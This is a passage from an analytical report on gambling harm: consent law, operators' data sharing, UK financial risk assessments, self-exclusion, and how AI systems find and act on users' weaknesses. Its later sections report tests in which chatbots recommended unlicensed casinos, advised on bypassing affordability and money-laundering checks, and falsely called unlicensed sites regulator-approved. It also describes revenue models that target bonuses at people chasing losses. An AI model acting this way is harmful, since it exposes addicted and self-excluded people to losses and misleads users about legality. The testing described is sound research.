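The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026. Its summary, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), explains that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person signified agreement through a statement or other clear action, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the person's mind, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

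Both Sky Betting and Gaming and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had argued that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem was relevant to whether the customer had consented. The court disagreed, going further than the company had asked. On this reading, a company could infer from a customer's betting that he was addicted and still rely on his click as consent, although gambling rules might separately forbid what it did next.

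One practical argument for the objective test is that a website can record what its customers click but can't examine each one's state of mind, so under the High Court's approach it could never be sure that a consent was valid. The objection is that a person with an addiction may be the least able to resist clicking and the most exposed to the consequences. The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court without resolving the whole dispute, and Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026) suggests that the judges' side remarks may have opened a different line of argument against companies.

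The ruling makes an explicit refusal more valuable, because a court that ignores a customer's hidden addiction can still recognise a clear written request for no marketing. The consent rules therefore seem to protect people who declare a weakness more than people whose weakness a company has only inferred.

### What gambling sites tell advertising platforms

Sky Betting and Gaming's use of data drew attention well before the High Court ruling. Christl (*Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry*, 2022) traced data flows between the company and firms including TransUnion, Adobe, Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The resulting profiles included signs of vulnerability and addictive behaviour. Clean Up Gambling, a campaign group, commissioned and published the investigation.

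The report alleged that the company had shared extensive personal data with others without customers' informed consent. The Information Commissioner opened an investigation in October 2022, according to the ICO's *Bonne Terre Limited reprimand*. The investigation ended in September 2024 with a reprimand for unlawfully placing cookies on users' devices, according to Slaughter and May's *Sky Betting case update*.

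Other gambling companies shared data too. In early 2025, the Observer newspaper investigated the Meta Pixel, code that website owners install and that reports visitors' activity to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Of 150 gambling sites tested, 52 sent data to Meta before visitors could consent, according to CADE's *UK gambling websites breach data protection laws*. Some companies then changed their sites, and the Information Commissioner's Office was reviewing the use of such tools.

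The reporter later saw advertisements from 49 gambling brands in one browsing session, according to Malwarebytes' *Gambling firms are secretly sharing your data with Facebook* (2025). Some of those brands had used the pixel within the rules. If the shared data led to their advertisements, one company's breach can help its rivals find customers, and a person who visits a single betting site may get offers from dozens. But this was one reporter's experience, and there was no comparison with an account that hadn't visited gambling sites. It also doesn't show how often such advertisements reach self-excluded people or lead them to bet.

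Advertisers can also reach vulnerable people without any gambling data. Open Rights Group's *Meta Requires More Transparency About Anti-Gambling Ads Than Gambling Ads* points out that they could target people who rent their homes or are looking for work, who may need money. Removing names from a betting company's mailing list does not prevent this kind of targeting.

A social media platform earns money from a gambling advertisement whether or not the advertiser has a licence. In January 2026, a Gambling Commission director accused Meta of ignoring illegal gambling advertisements that the regulator could find in Meta's own public ad library. "If we can find them then so can Meta," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Overlooks Illegal Online Gambling Ads, Says UK Watchdog* (2026). Meta isn't a gambling company, so the threat of losing a gambling licence cannot deter it.

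### The operators' defence

Companies usually attribute failures to mistakes, and regulators often agree. Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission fines Paddy Power and Betfair for self-exclusion breaches* reports that the Commission found no evidence that Paddy Power had sent its message on purpose. The Australian bookmaker Chasebet blamed a software error for its failure to promote BetStop in emails and on its website, and corrected the problem promptly, according to The Straight's *Bookie warned over BetStop breach as self-exclusion numbers grow*. Mismatched records can also cause failures at a company that is trying to comply. These explanations are plausible, but the incentive still affects how much a company spends on preventing mistakes.

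Companies also point to their safety tools. Kindred reported that 92.2% of the high-risk players it detected in the last quarter of 2024 improved after it intervened, up from 87.3% in the previous quarter. Some of the players' improvement may be regression to the mean, since the system probably flags people in their worst weeks. Kindred could check by delaying the less urgent interventions for a random group of flagged players and comparing the results.

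The industry's broadest argument is that strict rules send customers to unlicensed sites, where they have less protection. The argument has some merit, because those sites seek out people whom licensed companies turn away. Alex Ballinger, a Labour MP who has criticized such sites, told Investigate Europe that he believed they were deliberately targeting people trying to stop. If he is right, lax enforcement of exclusion by licensed companies protects nobody, though some customers remain exposed to unlicensed sites even when licensed companies enforce it well.

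How many customers move to unlicensed sites is much harder to establish. *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling*, a review of Nordic research, concludes that the lack of a standard method has let anyone produce an estimate to suit their own choices. The usual measure, the licensed companies' share of the market, can mislead. Suppose people lose £80 million a year at licensed companies and £20 million at unlicensed ones, a licensed share of 80%. If a strict rule then cuts licensed losses to £60 million and nobody moves, the licensed share falls to 75%. This looks like a shift to unlicensed sites, even though they have gained nothing.

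In the Swiss study, people who stayed excluded used foreign sites less often a year later, which gives some reason to doubt that exclusion causes a wholesale shift to those sites. The industry's argument applies better to rules that restrict customers who never asked for protection. Someone on a register has asked the licensed company to refuse them, and the company still has a duty to do so even if worse sellers exist.

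### Reducing the conflict of interest

With an independent register, the companies that profit from gaps in the exclusion list don't control it. If a company alone records exclusion requests, it also holds most of the evidence of its own failures. A separate register records who asked to be excluded and when, so a regulator can compare it with the company's accounts. The regulator can also use a register like BetStop to see which companies rarely check it.

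BetStop's fee discourages operators from checking the register often. Funding the register through a levy on gambling revenue instead would remove that disincentive, but it would also tie the register's income to the losses it exists to reduce, unless the government set the budget separately and adjusted the levy rate to meet it.

Regulators can raise the chance of detecting failures with test purchases, in which testers on the exclusion register try to open accounts and bet. If a company accepts 5% of excluded applicants, 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it accepts 1%, the chance is about 39%, so regulators need more attempts to detect failures at companies that make fewer of them. The testers would need realistic identities, including some with an old address or a shortened first name, because details that match the register exactly test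 only the easiest case.

Audits can find failures that testers miss, such as an old account that stayed open or a marketing list that nobody updated. They work best when they cover every excluded customer, since finding one failure then exposes the rest. Regulators should also be more lenient with companies that report their own errors, or companies may decide it is safer not to look for them. The Australian orders require companies to commission their own independent audits, which gives auditors some reason to please the companies that hire them. A regulator could remove much of that pressure by choosing the auditor and making the company pay.

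## Affordability checks and exclusion started by someone else

Only about one in seven people with problem gambling has ever self-excluded, so protecting the rest depends on someone else acting first. Britain requires online gambling companies to look for signs of financial trouble once a customer's spending passes a threshold. Some countries go further by capping what customers can deposit or lose, or by letting a relative, a gambling company or a public authority start an exclusion.

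### The check already in force

An affordability check, triggered by losses or deposits, examines whether a customer can afford what they spend. Britain has a light version in force and has approved a fuller one. Both use net deposits, the money a customer pays in minus the money they withdraw. A customer who deposits £700 in a month and withdraws £600 has net deposits of £100. Net deposits are only a rough guide to losses, because they also include money still in the account.

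The light version is the financial vulnerability check, a search of public records. According to the Gambling Commission's *Summary of checks overall*, it applied from 30 August 2024 to online customers whose net deposits reached £500 in 30 days, and the threshold fell to £150 on 28 February 2025. The company looks for a bankruptcy, a court judgment over an unpaid debt, or a formal arrangement with creditors. The Commission also considered making companies factor in a customer's postcode and job title, but dropped the idea after consultation.

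*Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026) reports that companies checked an average of 7% of their active accounts in the first three months, based on data covering about 90% of British online customers. Results came back within ten minutes in 78% of cases. Most companies found the information useful and saw no unintended consequences, though a few mentioned complaints from customers or worried about losing them to rivals. These are the companies' own accounts of the £500 threshold. The Commission has not yet published findings for the £150 threshold, which almost certainly catches many more people.

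Some companies wrongly believed they were receiving credit reference data. Others responded automatically to any court judgment, although a judgment may concern a small or disputed bill. Webster and Sutcliffe suggest companies could set a temporary deposit limit while staff look into the debt, instead of stopping the account.

Public records show money trouble only after it has reached a court or a formal insolvency process, so a woman three months behind on her mortgage would pass the check.

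### How a financial risk assessment works

The financial risk assessment, Britain's fuller check, is meant to find people like her. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, sets out the process for the Gambling Commission, where she directs major policy projects. It has four steps:

1. A customer's net deposits with a company pass the threshold.
2. The company sends the customer's details to a credit reference agency, a firm that records people's debts and repayments for lenders.
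3. The agency finds the customer's file and returns an overall risk rating, plus information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and any debt management plan.
4. The company considers the result alongside everything else it knows about the customer and decides what to do.

A default means a lender no longer expects the customer to repay a debt. The gambling company does not see the customer's bank account, and the assessment does not affect their credit score. If the result shows financial difficulty, the company might send the customer less marketing, help them set a deposit limit, or take stronger action. It does not have to stop them gambling, and the threshold is not a cap on spending.

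The Commission rejects the name "affordability check". Rhodes (2026) explains in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that the assessment takes no account of a customer's income or how much they could afford to gamble. It can therefore miss people who need help. A man who lost £40,000 of savings over a winter but paid every bill on time would pass every assessment until the savings ran out and he began to miss payments. Someone who borrows from relatives could pass for even longer, because those debts don't appear on a credit file.

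| | Financial vulnerability check | Financial risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Approved, with no start date announced |
| Trigger for people aged 25 and over | £150 net deposits in 30 days | Eventually, more than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days |
| Data | Public records | Credit reference data |
| Share of active accounts | 7% in three months, at the earlier £500 threshold | Under 3%, as a forecast for the final thresholds |

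Both thresholds apply to each company separately, so a customer who splits heavy spending among several companies may not trigger a check at any of them. A self-exclusion register covers them all.

### What the pilot tested

The Commission began a pilot with the largest online operators in September 2024. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2025) describes how the companies identified accounts that had passed high-spending thresholds during a past period and sent the details to credit reference agencies. The agencies then reported what an assessment would have shown when each account crossed the threshold. Stage one covered inactive customers and stage two active ones. The stage one figures come from the Gambling Commission's *Commission updates on progress of the Financial risk assessments pilot* (2025).

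| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | Over 530,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Accounts | About 300,000 | About 860,000 |
| Completed without the customer doing anything | 95% | 97% |
| Agency could not match the customer | 5% | 3% |

The government had forecast that only 80% of assessments would go through without the customer's involvement. The 97% includes "thin files", about 3% of the total, where the agency could identify the person but held little information and nothing adverse. The Commission treats a thin file as showing no financial risk. This spares young people and others who have never borrowed much from having to produce documents, but the agency has little evidence that they are not at risk.

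Suppose a company has 1,000,000 active accounts and 3% exceed the final thresholds. It would assess 30,000 customers, of whom 29,100 would notice nothing. The other 900, or about 0.1% of all accounts, would have to prove their identity properly and might have to show documents or share bank data. Under the government's forecast, there would have been 6,000 such customers.

The 0.1% is an estimate, because the 97% is a share of assessments, not accounts, and many accounts went to more than one agency. If each agency failed to match different customers, more than 3% of accounts would have had at least one failure. But if a company could try a second agency whenever the first failed, fewer than 3% would need documents.

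The pilot also found that, in data from two agencies, customers whose spending passed the thresholds were two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan as the agencies' comparison populations, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. These ratios give little indication of how common such problems are. If 2% of the comparison population had defaulted, the rate among heavy spenders would be between 4% and 10%, so at least nine in ten would have no recent default. The ratios also don't show that gambling caused the debts, though a company has reason to be careful with an indebted customer either way.

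The Commission used the pilot to find out how many customers the agencies could match, how quickly they could return a result, whether credit data gives a meaningful picture of a customer's finances, and how companies could use it. The results suggest that the checks can run at scale. They can't show whether the checks reduce harm, because no company acted on any of them. The government's evaluation of its gambling reforms won't show this yet either, because it covers only measures already in force, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*. The Commission plans to publish a report on those measures by the end of 2026.

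Introducing the checks in stages would allow a proper test. Researchers could compare customers who deposit slightly more than the threshold with those who deposit slightly less, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. They would need to track missed payments and total gambling across all companies for at least a year. A fall in deposits at the company that ran the check would not be enough to show that the check worked, because customers might have moved their gambling to a rival.

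### When the agencies disagree

Some credit reference agencies use records from industries that others leave out, and each rates risk in its own way. Harris Hagan, a law firm, notes that a "green" rating meant different things at different agencies in stage one. In stage two, companies still received conflicting results without enough information to explain them. The same customer could therefore get a call about their finances from one betting company and a bonus offer from another, just because the companies use different agencies.

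In July 2026, Rhodes replied that the differences most likely reflect an underestimate of someone's difficulties, or delays in adding and removing warnings. If she is right, the inconsistency will cause few false alarms but will leave some people who are in trouble without help. She also argues that companies' current methods are far less consistent, which is probably true, since each company chooses its own data sources and interprets them in its own way.

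Gambling companies were to blame for some of the failed matches. That August, *Reminder of identity verification requirements for remote operators* (Rhodes and Webster, 2026) warned that companies had recorded some of their highest-spending customers under an initial or a nickname, or at a business address. Other companies had registered people under their middle names, which also stopped their details from matching Gamstop's register. A single inaccurate sign-up record can therefore prevent a company from both enforcing a customer's exclusion and seeing their debts.

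Companies also have a commercial reason to check identity carefully at sign-up. More than a quarter of complaints to the Commission's contact centre concern identity checks, and customers are often annoyed that a company took their deposits but asked for proof of identity only when they tried to withdraw money.

### The July 2026 decision

On 7 July 2026, the Gambling Commission announced that it would introduce financial risk assessments in stages. The thresholds in its announcement, *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), are all for net deposits, and the lower ones apply to high-risk groups such as people under 25.

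| Stage | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First, largest companies only | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Intermediate | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Final | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed £5,000 in a day, so at first the checks will miss most of the people they are eventually meant to cover. The first-stage checks will also miss steady losses. A customer who deposits £1,500 every week would exceed the final 90-day threshold within three weeks but never trigger a first-stage check.

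During the early stages, the Commission will not penalise a company for failing to act on an assessment, as long as it meets its other licence conditions. This is meant to stop nervous companies from closing every flagged account, but it also weakens the incentive to help, because a company can ignore an assessment and keep earning money from the customer. Another rule may well apply, though, since companies already have to watch for signs of harm and respond to them, and an ignored warning could become evidence against the company.

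The Commission made its decision before outsiders could examine the full results. *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme* (Evans, 2026) reported in August that the Commission would not publish the pilot data until September. In November, the Commission formed a delivery group and a credit information group to prepare for the launch (*UKGC Sets Up Two Groups For Financial Risk Checks*, 2026). *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year. In early December, the assessments still had no announced start date.

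### The objections

Many customers dislike the idea of betting companies checking their finances. In 2023, the data protection regulator concluded that the law allows such checks if companies are open about them and keep them proportionate. Companies that use shared credit data must normally contribute their own, but the Gambling Commission says the credit industry exempted gambling companies. Lenders therefore don't receive records of customers' bets through this data sharing. Without the exemption, a check meant to protect someone in debt might have made it harder for them to get a mortgage.

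The Gambling Commission also argues that the assessments will be less intrusive than current checks. Some companies ask heavy spenders for bank statements, a practice the Commission calls outdated, inconsistent and disproportionate. A credit check that the customer never notices seems better than a demand for three months of statements. But companies may still ask for documents for other reasons, such as checking for money laundering, so customers may not see as much improvement as the Commission hopes.

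Critics also ask why gambling needs such a check when buying a car doesn't. Rhodes answers that Parliament regulates gambling partly because it can cause harm. A gambler may also spend more the same night to try to recover a loss, which a car buyer is unlikely to do.

The gambling and horseracing industries strongly oppose the assessments, and several MPs called for a pause, according to Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says*. Racing has a direct stake because bookmakers pay it a levy on their profits from racing bets. The day after the July announcement, *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale'* (Evans, 2026) reported the industry's angry response. The Commission accepts that revenue will fall but says most of the fall will come from heavy spenders in financial difficulty, whose gambling the policy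 is meant to reduce.

How far revenue falls depends heavily on how companies treat the customers they assess who are not in financial difficulty. Suppose assessed customers supply 50% of a company's revenue, and those in financial difficulty supply 5% of the total. If the customers in difficulty halve their spending, the company loses 2.5% of its revenue. If customers who supply 5% of the remaining 45% take offence and leave, it loses another 2.25%. These shares are invented, but they show why the industry and the Commission can expect very different costs from the same policy. The industry fears that solvent customers will leave, while the Commission expects them not to notice the check.

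The same disagreement underlies the argument about unlicensed sites. Rhodes says the risk of driving customers to them depends on what a company does after the check, and that replacing document requests should reduce it. She also points out that the assessments are not yet in use, so they can't already have driven anyone away, as some press coverage claimed they had.

The Commission's own research gives some support to the worry about displacement. *UKGC Study* (2026) used bank data and found that 91% of people who had made repeated payments to illegal operators also used licensed ones, and 45% scored 8 or more on the PGSI. Many of the people the checks are meant to help may therefore already know where else to gamble. Suddenly closing their accounts could easily move their losses out of sight, whereas lowering their deposit limits and ending bonus offers might not. But the study can't show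 how they would react to either, because it took place before the assessments began.

### Loss limits and income checks in other countries

British customers can keep losing money after they pass the threshold, whereas a mandatory loss limit stops customers who reach it. In Norway, the state-owned company Norsk Tipping has a legal monopoly on most gambling and requires customers to identify themselves, so it can limit each person's total losses across its games. In 2016 it set a ceiling of 20,000 kroner a month. Such a limit protects someone who has no debts yet, such as the man spending his savings. It also restricts wealthy customers who could afford to lose far more, and it can't stop anyone from using a foreign site.

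Germany has many private gambling companies, so it uses a central system to enforce a monthly deposit limit, normally €1,000, across them. Customers can get a higher limit if they show they can afford it. Since October 2024, online gambling companies in the Netherlands have had to check a customer's finances before letting them deposit more than €700 a month, or €300 if they are under about 24. In the United States, the proposed SAFE Bet Act also includes affordability checks.

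The Dutch rule is much closer to a true affordability check than the British one, because it depends on whether the customer's income can support their gambling. It could therefore catch someone who gambles too much for their wages but hasn't yet missed a payment. It is also more intrusive, because the company needs evidence of income from people who may have no financial problem.

Mandatory limits are bound to reduce the largest losses at the companies that apply them, so a fall in those companies' revenue is weak evidence of success. It is harder to establish whether people's total losses and debts also fall. In the trial by Ivanova and colleagues, prompts to set voluntary limits did not reduce gambling, which gives some reason for caution. Mandatory limits may do better, because customers can't choose a figure too high to affect them.

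### Exclusion without the person's request

In several countries, other people can start an exclusion:

- **Germany.** Gambling companies must exclude a customer if what their staff see, or what others report, gives them good reason to believe that the person is addicted, over-indebted or staking far more than their income allows. These bans go on OASIS, the same register that holds self-exclusions, and normally last at least a year.
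- **Netherlands.** A relative or a gambling company can ask the regulator to put someone on CRUKS, the national register. The regulator investigates and can impose a six-month exclusion.
- **Singapore.** A close relative can apply for an order barring someone from the country's casinos, and a committee considers the case. The law also bars undischarged bankrupts automatically, so a court's bankruptcy order leads to a casino ban without anyone having to show that the person gambles too much.

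These rules can reach people who would never sign up themselves, including those who don't think they have a problem. They also help families, who may lose their home because of someone else's gambling. Britain's Gamstop has no such rules.

Involuntary exclusion is harder to justify than self-exclusion. When people exclude themselves, their earlier wish overrides a later one, but both wishes are their own. With an involuntary ban, somebody else overrides the person's present wish, and that somebody may be wrong or have bad motives. For example, a controlling husband could report his wife's occasional bingo as an addiction. Australia's BetStop treats registering someone else without their consent as misuse. Singapore lets a relative apply for a ban, but the relative must convince a committee.

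Heavy spending alone is poor evidence that a customer has been harmed. Forrest and McHale cite figures implying that if a company excluded everyone who exceeded suggested safe limits, at least 88 of every 100 people excluded would not have been harmed. A mistaken deposit limit or phone call inconveniences a customer only slightly, so weak evidence may be enough for those measures. A year-long ban needs stronger evidence, and the person should be able to respond to that evidence and appeal the ban.

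Someone who never asked for a ban also has less reason to cooperate with it. Breach rates among self-excluders, already high in the Swedish surveys, may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond when a relative or a company excludes them. A person who resents the ban may immediately look for another site, but a ban imposed during a crisis could also give them the break they needed.

### The same data can protect people or help target them

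A company has to know that a customer is in financial trouble to protect them, but it could also use that knowledge to take more of their money. A person in arrears, for example, may be unusually tempted by an offer that promises a quick win. Rhodes says the new rules will require companies to use the assessments only for regulatory purposes and not commercial ones.

A clean result is also commercially valuable. It shows that a customer who has just deposited £5,000 in a day is paying their debts, which a sales team would want to know before offering free bets and hospitality. A ban only on targeting people in difficulty would still allow companies to use clean results this way. The regulator could check for this by comparing the offers that customers with similar spending received before and after their assessments. If customers with clean results started to get more bonuses, the company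 would have to explain why.

Companies can reduce the temptation by keeping the results from marketing staff, who only need to know whom to stop contacting. But if a customer disappears from the mailing list the day after a large deposit, an experienced marketer may still guess why.

The British rules bind companies that hold a gambling licence, but the public records used in the financial vulnerability check are also open to others, including high-cost lenders and unlicensed casinos. These businesses could use a bankruptcy notice to target someone with offers, even if the same notice has led a licensed company to stop sending them.

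## How AI systems find and act on a person's weaknesses

A business can look for people in financial trouble by reading bankruptcy notices. Software often doesn't need such records, because it can use people's behaviour to identify who is likely to respond to an offer. A chatbot can do harm just by answering a question, even with no information about the person asking. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

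| System | How it could harm someone with a gambling addiction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | Learns who responds to gambling advertisements and shows them more | Reporters have found advertisements aimed at excluded people, but the software's part in this is inferred |
| Gambling company's own model | Chooses bonuses using data that also reveals harm | Companies hold the data, but how often they use it this way is unknown |
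| Chatbot that answers a request | Recommends a casino that doesn't check the register | Shown repeatedly in public chatbots |
| Chatbot built to hold attention | Presses people to stay, or treats susceptible users differently | Pressure shown in public apps, targeting of susceptible users only in simulations |

### Advertising systems that learn who responds

Each time someone opens a social feed, many advertisers compete for the same space. A typical platform estimates how likely the person is to do what each advertiser wants, such as clicking or making a deposit, and multiplies that chance by what the advertiser will pay for it. The platform usually shows the advertisement with the highest expected payment. It bases its estimates on what the person has clicked and visited, and on what similar people did next.

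Suppose a casino pays an advertising platform £50 for each new customer who makes a deposit. The platform estimates that an average viewer has a 0.1% chance of depositing after seeing the casino's advertisement, while a man who has visited three betting sites after midnight this week has a 2% chance. Showing him the advertisement is worth £1 to the platform (0.02 × £50), compared with 5p for the average viewer, so he will see it far more often.

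A gambling platform can in effect infer a user's weakness without labelling anyone an addict. People who can't stop depositing make a lot of deposits, so a system that looks for likely depositors will tend to find them. Deleting a field marked "addict" would change nothing, because the platform only estimates each user's chance of depositing.

Who sees the ads also depends on the goal the advertiser chooses. A casino that pays per click may reach many people who are just curious. If it asks the platform to maximise the amount deposited, finding heavy losers helps the software meet that goal, because the top 1% of British accounts supply more than a third of revenue.

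When the man joins a register, the platform may not change its estimate, because it still has his browsing history. Licensed companies have to take him off their marketing lists, and once they stop bidding to show him ads, an unlicensed operator may be able to reach him more cheaply. This is an inference from how such auctions work, and nobody seems to have measured it.

There is better evidence that some advertisers want to reach excluded people. The Dutch radio station BNR searched Facebook for terms related to Cruks, the Dutch self-exclusion register, which more than 100,000 people have joined. BNR found that unlicensed gambling sites were aiming advertisements on Facebook and Instagram at people on the register (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Illegal gambling ads on Meta target vulnerable gamblers*).

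The investigation doesn't separate the effect of the advertisers' choices from that of Meta's software. An advertisement that mentions the register would attract excluded people even if the platform showed it at random. To isolate the software's effect, researchers could recruit people on the register and compare how often they see an ordinary gambling advertisement with how often similar people do. If 1% of the eligible audience were on the register but 5% of the people who saw the advertisement were, Meta's software would be reaching them at five times the expected rate.

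### Gambling companies' own models

A gambling company knows more about its customers' gambling than an advertising platform does. It can record every deposit, bet and cancelled withdrawal, and use these records to estimate which customers are being harmed. A common way to build a model for this is to look for patterns in how customers behaved in the weeks before they self-excluded, then score current customers by how closely their behaviour matches.

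Most people with a gambling problem never self-exclude. A model trained on those who did learns to recognise people who are likely to ask for help, and may miss people who gamble just as harmfully but differ in other ways.

The company can use the same records to decide who gets a bonus. Suppose a £10 bonus leads an ordinary customer to lose an extra £8, and a customer who is chasing losses to lose an extra £60. A model that maximises revenue will send the bonus only to the second customer, because the company would gain £50 from him and lose £2 on the other. The model can do this without a harm score, and the marketing staff may never learn why it chose him.

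A company could prevent many of these offers by barring promotions to anyone with a high harm score. That works only if the harm model gives high scores to the customers the promotions model rates as most profitable. An auditor could test this by checking whether customers who later self-excluded had received more bonuses than others with similar spending.

How often companies exploit customers this way is unknown, but the profiles Christl found at Sky Betting and Gaming show that the data needed to do it exists. Regulators have also begun to look at the design of gambling sites. A study for the Dutch regulator, *Gedragsbeïnvloeding op online kansspelplatformen* (Van den Broek and de Jonge, 2025), set out to identify and classify the helpful and harmful ways gambling platforms influence their customers.

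### Using the same signals to offer help

*Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak et al., 2026) describes how similar models could support recovery. Cravings, temptations and self-control change from hour to hour, so a weekly appointment can miss the moment someone is about to relapse. Phones and online accounts record behaviour continuously, and software could use those records to predict risk and offer support when it is most needed. Researchers call this a just-in-time adaptive intervention.

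A man recovering from a gambling addiction might agree to let an app watch for late-night visits to betting sites. When it detected one, the app could suggest that he call a friend or offer to turn on his bank's gambling block. Over time it could learn which suggestions he acts on and stop sending the ones he ignores.

Eken and colleagues say recent studies have shown that addiction risk can be predicted from digital traces. They also list unsolved problems, including poor data, models that don't work well for new groups of people, and users who lose interest. Even an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a prompt will help. In the trial by Ivanova and colleagues, deposit-limit prompts did not reduce gambling.

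Even a fairly good model will flag many people who have no gambling problem. Suppose 4% of a company's 100,000 customers have a gambling problem, roughly the share among past-year gamblers in the British survey. If the company's model correctly flags 80% of those customers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will flag 3,200 people who have a problem and 9,600 who don't.

| | With a gambling problem | Without one |
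|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Flagged | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 86,400 |

Only a quarter of the 12,800 flagged customers have a gambling problem, so the flagging is accurate enough to justify sending a private message offering help but not closing accounts.

Who runs a model that predicts gambling relapse may matter more than how accurate it is. A casino could use the prediction to time an offer of free spins, which a charity or clinic has no reason to do. If a gambling company runs the model, someone outside the company should be able to check what the company does after each alert.

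### Chatbots that recommend casinos

When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot to recommend an online casino, it draws on its training text and often on a live web search, both of which contain a lot of gambling marketing. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, argues that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and that AI models pick up their marketing language. This is plausible, but the tests described here examined only the chatbots' answers, so they don't confirm it.

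Dimas was commenting on the broadest of these tests, which Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) report in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*. Journalists at Investigate Europe tried seven chatbots in ten European countries over two weeks. They asked in each country's language for various kinds of casino, including those with the biggest bonuses and those that don't ask for proof of age. In three-quarters of replies, the chatbots recommended sites without a European licence.

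Many of the prompts asked for features that licensed operators could not legally offer, so the overall rate measures how often the chatbots complied with risky requests. The answers to more ordinary prompts are in some ways more worrying. When reporters in Greece asked only for good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT recommended ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Copilot also recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria.

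The chatbots differed in how readily they complied. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini recommended unlicensed operators in all ten countries when reporters asked for sites outside self-exclusion schemes or without identity checks. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming any. Copilot in France listed ten casinos that don't check identity, but it warned of fraud and didn't encourage using them. However, all seven chatbots gave recommendations when asked for casinos that Gamstop doesn't cover.

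The Guardian, a partner in the investigation, focused on Britain. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026) reports that the British test put six prompts about unlicensed casinos to five chatbots, and that all five could be pushed into recommending illegal operators. Some also gave advice on avoiding checks meant to detect money laundering or unaffordable gambling. Meta AI called Gamstop's restrictions "a real pain". Only Copilot and ChatGPT began any answers with a health warning, and only two chatbots mentioned support services for addiction.

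The British test shows that the chatbots would give dangerous advice to an excluded person who asked for it, but not how many such people ask or what they lose. Reporters asked the questions, and the test didn't follow anyone who acted on an answer. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, therefore overstates the findings by classing them as direct harm to vulnerable people.

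#### The Dutch test and its sponsor

Half a year later, a Dutch test found much the same problem. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports that all ten assistants tested named at least one operator without a Dutch licence. Eight did so in response to neutral or leading questions, and four of the ten did so after a single question. Five assistants, possibly including some of the same ones under more explicit questioning, refused twice and then gave names on the third attempt. Claude was one of those five, despite its relative caution in March.

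Copilot, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat also presented unlicensed brands as legal or approved by the Dutch regulator. Copilot listed fifty supposedly legal casinos and wrongly said that all of them were connected to Cruks. An excluded person who believed this might expect those casinos to refuse them. A first-time online gambler might choose an unlicensed casino while trying to stay within the law.

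The test's sponsor, the Keurmerk Verantwoorde Affiliates (KVA), has a commercial interest in the result. KVA is a quality label for affiliate websites. These sites earn a fee per click, registration or deposit (van der Beek, 2026, *Ai‑aanbieders verspreiden valse informatie over illegale goksites*). People who ask a chatbot where to gamble may never visit an affiliate site, so KVA's members stand to gain if the public distrusts chatbots.

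The tester was not independent of the sponsor either. XY Legal Solutions ran the test (Evans, 2026, *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved*) and also founded KVA, according to FocusGN's *Study warns unlicensed gambling operators share personal data*. Still, anyone can check a casino's name against the regulator's public list, and the journalists, who had no such interest, got similar results.

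The study's design made a failure likely. *Onderzoek KVA* (Noeken, 2026) describes three series of three questions. Even the neutral series included a request for the top fifty casinos and another for popular international gambling sites. If fewer than fifty casinos hold a Dutch licence, an assistant can complete the list only by including unlicensed ones. It should still have given a shorter list instead of adding them.

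"All ten" and "three-quarters of replies" also measure different things, so the first result isn't necessarily worse. An assistant with a 25% chance of naming an unlicensed operator in each answer would have about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in nine independent answers (1 − 0.75⁹). KVA describes its sample as indicative and notes that answers can vary depending on when a question is asked or whether the model has been updated.

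#### A later test in Texas

*Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a more controlled test, run for Princeton University in October 2026. The researchers used free accounts with no history, asked five chatbots the same questions ten times each, and coded every answer by hand. Their imaginary user lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, although betting on elections is a crime in Texas.

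In 48 of 50 runs, the chatbot pointed the user to a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In 37 runs, it presented this as a lawful way to bet. Fewer than half of the answers about where to bet mentioned that Texas bans election betting, although every chatbot mentioned the ban when the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether such betting was legal there.

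The law is less clear than for an unlicensed casino, since prediction market companies argue that federal rules override the state ban and courts have disagreed. The result is still useful because it shows that the chatbots had the relevant information but often failed to use it when someone asked for help with a bet. Better licence data, which KVA recommends, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

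| Test | What testers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peigné and Portocarrero, 7 chatbots, 10 countries | Casinos, often ones with few checks | Unlicensed sites in three-quarters of replies |
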